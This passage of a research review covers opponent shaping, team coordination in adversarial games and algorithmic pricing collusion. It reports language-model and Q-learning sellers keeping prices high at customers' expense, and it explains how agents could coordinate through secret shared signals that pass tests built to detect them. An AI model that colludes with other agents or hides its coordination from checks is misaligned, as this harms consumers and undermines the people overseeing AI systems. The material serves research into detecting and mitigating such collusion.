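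Training shapers against each other can avoid this. The M-FOS pairs in the table first trained against naive learners and gradually switched to playing each other. They ended up with policies close to tit-for-tat.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new shaping method, DUOS, and ran a tournament between it and several others. After each 20-round match, DUOS uses a network to update its policy. The network's input includes both players' moves and DUOS's own payoffs, but not the opponent's payoffs or policy. DUOS's training opponents included copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies. Another entrant, SHAPER, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* introduced in 2023, also relies only on its own history.

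The next table shows what each method won per round in matching pennies over 50 matches. This version of LOLA had to estimate its opponent's policy from that opponent's moves.

| | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | 0.47 | 0.16 | – | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| **SHAPER** | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | – | −0.01 |
| **DUOS** | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 | – |

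M-FOS won the most from the naive learner but lost heavily to SHAPER. A player who steers a learner departs from equilibrium play, so another shaper can exploit that player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earned 3 points each, M-FOS and SHAPER averaged 1.42 and 1.35 against each other after training only against naive learners. Two DUOS agents earned 2.93 each. DUOS also exploited naive learners, which by the end cooperated in 93 percent of rounds while DUOS cooperated in 16 percent.

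Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS was shaping its opponent or had found a good fixed strategy. They replayed each run with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, while the naive learner kept learning as before. The naive learner cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds, so its cooperation in the original runs must have depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy.

Other methods adjust the shaper's rewards. Advantage Alignment (2025) makes an agent more likely to help another player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and more likely to harm that player when the agent has done worse. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the method also works with more than two agents. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because they failed in all six attempts to reproduce its published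 prisoner's dilemma result.

To make DUOS harder to exploit, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents against its current update rule and added them to the opponents it trained against. This reduced its exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round. The new opponents could see DUOS's policy after each update before choosing their own, which no tournament entrant could do.

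## Several agents against one: coordination and collusion

An equilibrium strategy loses the guarantee it gives in a two-player zero-sum game when there are three or more players, because equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who changes strategy alone. Two players who change together may both gain at the expense of a third.

### An equilibrium strategy against two opponents

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each secretly choose heads or tails. The team wins a point from the adversary if the teammates choose the same side and the adversary chooses the other. The table shows the team's points.

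| | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Both teammates: heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Both teammates: tails** | 1 | 0 |
| **Teammates differ** | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, all three players choose heads half the time and the team wins a quarter of the rounds. If one teammate always plays heads instead, the team still wins a quarter. If both do, it wins half. Over a thousand rounds, the adversary then loses about 500 points instead of 250, although it is still playing its equilibrium strategy.

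If both teammates always play heads, an adversary who notices can always play heads too, and the team then wins nothing. To keep winning half the rounds, the teammates have to switch sides together at moments the adversary can't predict. They can do this by secretly sharing a coin flip and both playing whatever it shows, because the adversary guesses it correctly only half the time.

Teammates who randomize separately can't guarantee winning more than a quarter of rounds. If they play heads with probabilities p and q, the team wins a share pq of rounds against an adversary who always plays tails, and (1 − p)(1 − q) against one who always plays heads. Multiplying the two shares gives p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller share is at most 1/4.

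It now matters who commits first, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. If the teammates announce their separate probabilities first, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the rounds. If the adversary announces first, the teammates can both pick the side it plays less often, so the best it can do is play each side half the time and limit its losses to half the rounds.

### What a team can secure

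In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), von Stengel and Koller studied teams whose members share the same payoffs but randomize independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium gives such a team the highest payoff it can guarantee against an adversary. In the example, both teammates play each action with probability 1/2, which guarantees the team an expected payoff of 1/4.

The team can also end up in a worse equilibrium. If all three players always choose heads, the team wins nothing, and neither teammate can improve the result alone. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), von Stengel and Koller proved that no equilibrium is better for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium. With enough communication, the team can do better than that equilibrium, because it then acts as a single player in a two-player zero-sum game.

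Basilico, Celli and colleagues (*Team-maxmin equilibrium*, 2016) calculated how much a team can lose when its members randomize separately instead of using a shared signal. With n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, the signal can multiply the team's payoff by as much as m^(n − 2). The worst case is a game where the team wins only if everyone, including the adversary, picks the same action. Four teammates with ten actions each would win one round in 10 with a shared signal and one in 10,000 without it.

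In most games, teammates lose much less by acting separately. In large random games with two teammates, Basilico and colleagues found that a shared signal raised the team's payoff by only about 15 percent on average. Random games modelled on price competition were an exception, where the signal seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

To find the best coordinated strategy for a one-move game, a program can treat each combination of the teammates' moves as one action and solve the resulting two-player game. This is straightforward in principle, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Finding the best separate strategies is computationally hard even for small teams. One practical method repeatedly optimizes one teammate's strategy while holding the others fixed. It can get stuck if it starts from strategies that always play a single move. In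 the coin example, a team that starts with both members always playing heads can't improve by changing one member at a time. Basilico and colleagues therefore restarted the method from many random starting points, which brought it very close to the best solutions they found for teams of two.

Games with several moves are harder because teammates may see different things and be unable to talk during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) compares forms of coordination in such games and shows that the team's loss from weaker coordination can become arbitrarily large as the game grows. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) notes that finding optimal play is NP-hard even for a team of two. Earlier programs added joint plans to a list one at a time, much as PSRO does with policies. *Team Belief DAG* instead represents the team's options in a form that allows regret minimization.

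### Using moves as a signal

Teammates without a shared coin to flip might use the record of play instead. Suppose both copy the adversary's previous move. If the adversary plays at random, the teammates always agree with each other, win half the rounds, and each produce a random-looking sequence. But the adversary also sees the record, and once it works out the rule, it can win every round by repeating its own last move.

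A test for links between one player's choices and an opponent's earlier moves would detect either copier, but not teammates who follow a secret list of coin flips agreed on before play. Neither teammate's choices depend on earlier moves, so each would pass every test designed for a single player.

The same kind of test can detect them if it compares the two teammates' choices in the same round. Two independent players who each play heads half the time have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing ten times in a row. If the teammates agreed in only 60 percent of rounds, detecting the coordination would take about 194 rounds, as for the repeater discussed earlier. The adversary would then know that the two are coordinating, but it still couldn't predict the next flip and would go on losing half the rounds.

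Such tests have to allow for how often each player makes each choice overall. Two players who independently choose heads 90 percent of the time agree in 82 percent of rounds without coordinating. Large groups also produce many false alarms. A tournament with 223 entrants has 24,753 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5 percent level would flag over 1,200 of them even if none were coordinating.

Sixty of the programs in a 2004 repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament came from the University of Southampton. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), who built the Southampton programs, explain that the organisers had changed the rules of Robert Axelrod's original tournaments by letting researchers enter more than one program and by adding noise, so that a program's actual move sometimes differed from the one it had chosen.

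According to *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, the Southampton programs opened each match with a known series of five to ten moves to recognize each other. One then sacrificed itself so that the other could win repeatedly. Under the payoffs commonly used in these tournaments, a program earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 when both cooperate. Against outsiders, the Southampton programs defected to keep their opponents' scores down. Southampton took the top three places, and its sacrificed programs filled many of the bottom ones, according to a report quoted in *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004).

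With a longer opening, an unrelated program is less likely to match the code by chance, but noise is more likely to spoil it. A program choosing its moves at random would match a five-move code one time in 32 and a ten-move code one time in 1,024. If 5 percent of moves came out wrong, a program would play all five moves correctly 77 percent of the time, but all ten only 60 percent. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, analyse how this recognition problem affects the team's chance of winning.

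Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* had described a similar mechanism in biology, the "secret handshake". Suppose two animals earn 1 each if they both follow custom A, 2 each if they both follow custom B, and nothing if they differ. In a population that follows A, a lone follower of B earns nothing. Then a mutant appears that carries a signal that does not itself reduce its earnings. It follows B when its partner also has the signal, and A otherwise. If mutants make up a share s of the population, they earn 1 + s on average while the others earn 1, so the mutants spread.

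Nobody gains by cheating in this example, because following A against a partner who follows B earns nothing. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a program can profit by faking the signal and then defecting. A fixed opening is easy to copy once an outsider has seen it, and soon after the 2004 tournament, a commenter in *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* suggested writing a program that imitated the Southampton winners.

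### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The Southampton programmers designed their signal by hand. Economists have studied, mostly in markets, whether learning programs can coordinate without being instructed to. Repeated pricing is not a zero-sum game, because sellers can all earn more if they all keep prices high, at their customers' expense. A seller may also benefit from being predictable, since a rival that expects to be punished for cutting its price has a reason not to.

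Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is about 1.93. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. It kept an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. After each period it updated one estimate:

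new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × best Q after the new pair of prices).

The factor of 0.95 makes future profit count almost as much as present profit. The programs initially chose prices at random and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They were not instructed to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

The sellers earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over the one-round equilibrium, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. With the same learning settings, the share fell from 85 percent for two sellers to 64 percent for three and 56 percent for four.

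To find out why nobody undercut, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the rival cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both sellers then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. Counting future profits, the forced cut typically reduced that seller's profit by 3 to 4 percent, and cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which suggests that prices were not simply drifting back to their earlier level.

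The high prices also largely disappeared in markets where punishment couldn't sustain them. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned only modest extra profits. Sellers that weighted the next period's profit at 35 percent of the current period's earned 16 percent of the cartel gain, and the limited choice of prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that.

A trained seller's rival could rarely have gained even half a percent by switching to a best response, so Calvano and colleagues conclude that even a clever opponent would have little scope to exploit trained sellers. But in a game that isn't zero-sum, a small gain for the opponent can still come with a large loss for the seller. Calvano and colleagues left open whether an opponent could exploit sellers that are still learning.

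### Training time and the meaning of collusion

With a moderate amount of exploration, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. But Calvano and colleagues argue that profits began to rise long before that, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first.

Their own test shows a limit of such training. When they paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. Programs trained separately with the same learning rule may therefore not share the conventions they need to cooperate. The re-paired sellers recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

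A deeper objection is that high prices may come from poor learning. A seller that explores too little may never learn that undercutting is profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews several such criticisms. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that insufficient exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Banchio and Mantegazza traced high prices to the structure of the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns what other prices would have earned. *Less than meets the eye*, a paper by Lambin listed in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), points to simultaneous experiments as another source of apparent collusion. When both sellers try new prices at the same time, each may attribute its profits to its own price when they depended on both.

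Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*. They argued that programs exploring at random do learn real collusion, and that the conflicting results came from programs that explored mechanically. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible. They concluded that the amount and type of exploration determine whether high prices come from real collusion. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The forced price cuts in the 2020 experiment are better evidence because they showed that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts.

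Other learning rules often lead to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of seven standard rules in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a rule called UCB had reached competitive prices. Two sellers using UCB, which favours options whose value is still uncertain, stayed near the highest allowed price. In this market, two sellers with no swap regret must end up close to the competitive price, whereas ordinary no-regret learning can still lead to high prices.

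Lee cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not after only one did. This is consistent with coordination between the programs, but the researchers couldn't force a price cut to see whether it would be punished. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) explains that American and European competition law require evidence of an agreement or concerted practice, and that no jurisdiction had penalised independent programs that learned to collude entirely by themselves.

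### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning sellers do. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that slow learning and possible exploitation by competitors were practical barriers to using Q-learning sellers. Fish and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 sellers a short instruction to maximize long-run profit in the kind of market Calvano and colleagues had used. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose.

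Most such experiments used identical or nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Lee tested mixtures of the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination. The one-round equilibrium price was 1.33 and the cartel price was 2.05. The table shows selected results for the last 50 periods.

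| Sellers | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

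The GPT sellers' prices usually drifted above the cartel price. This lost them customers and kept their profits low, so a measure based on profit alone would have made them look competitive.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent high prices. Pairs of Gemini and Claude sellers did better together than either model did alone, while the market with one of each of the four models was close to competitive. These comparisons are uncertain because, after correcting for the number of combinations tested, only the four-model result remained significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee also reviews, found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

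The high prices in Lee's markets seem to depend less on punishment than those of the Q-learners. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. In the mixed market with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers raised the general price level, but their rivals got most of the benefit. DeepSeek sellers charged an average of six cents less than Gemini sellers and earned more, by 28 percent of the gap between cartel and competitive profit.

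Bichler and colleagues found that the same broad type of model can behave very differently depending on how a firm uses it. Some sellers saw a full list of recent prices, including the rival's, and named one price each period. These sellers kept prices high when playing each other, even in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Other sellers saw only summaries and set probabilities for different prices over the next 25 or 50 periods, and they moved towards competitive prices. In a separate market with differentiated products, asking for probabilities instead of one price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history had the largest effects, although individual runs varied widely.

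In one run, a language model used a rival's predictable rule to raise both prices. The rival raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it by one step after making none. From the third period on, the language model matched the rival's price exactly, so the two split the customers. This counted as a sale under the rival's rule, so the rival raised its price again. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there. The rule helped both sellers here, although it would have put the rival at a disadvantage in matching pennies.

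Faster learners can exploit a seller that keeps its price high. Coin betting, a method that learns what every price would have earned, kept its price one or two steps below the language model's and took 71 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods. The language model that set probabilities undercut four slower learning rules and took 71 to 72 percent of the profit against them over 2,000 periods.

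Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Lee uses it for profits well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring punishment that keeps prices high, and some of the language models' high prices may not meet that definition.

### What copies of one model share

Copies of a language model have the same weights, so they can behave alike without communicating. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, while the opening prices of the DeepSeek and GPT sellers varied much more. An identical opening gives copies a shared starting point for coordination, but it can also make them fail together. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00, far above the cartel price, and each earned less than half the competitive profit.

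A shared bias can help teammates coordinate, but unlike a shared secret coin, it leaves them predictable to an adversary who knows it. If the teammates in the coin example are two copies of a model that each independently choose heads 90 percent of the time, they win 41 percent of rounds against a random adversary, compared with 25 percent if they chose heads half the time. Against an adversary who knows the bias and always plays heads, they win 1 percent. The language models' measured preferences for the first option in a list could act as a shared bias of this kind. To have a shared secret coin, the copies would need the same random numbers, hidden from the adversary.

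An opponent can also pool what it learns from different copies. If 100 copies each repeat their last choice 60 percent of the time, three rounds with each would be enough to detect the habit. The opponent could then exploit every copy, as long as the copies kept the same policy and ran under similar prompts. An opponent with access to the model could detect the habit without playing them, by running a copy itself and recording its choices.

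Training the agents separately or letting them keep learning can weaken this advantage. For example, an opponent who learned to beat one of the Q-learning sellers might gain little against the next, because the sellers developed different strategies.

### The missing experiments in zero-sum games

None of the experiments above shows that learning agents come to collude in games like matching pennies. Two players can't collude in the ordinary game because it is zero-sum. Collusion is possible in the three-player version, but the research on team-maxmin equilibrium calculates what a team could achieve without testing whether independent learners would discover it. The Southampton programs coordinated because their programmers designed them to, and they played the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't zero-sum.

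The pricing results don't fill this gap. Sellers can coordinate openly because a customer can't lower their prices by predicting them. Teammates in the coin game need a signal that helps them agree but that the adversary can't read. If they see only the public record and share no secret, the adversary can also learn any rule they learn from it. An experiment would have to measure whether the team wins more than a quarter of rounds, and whether it still does after the adversary has had time to learn.

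Evidence on whether copies of a model share the same exploitable patterns is also indirect. Foster measured similar biases across repeated runs of the same language models, and Lee found identical opening prices, but neither trained an opponent against one copy and then tested that opponent against other copies in a repeated zero-sum game.
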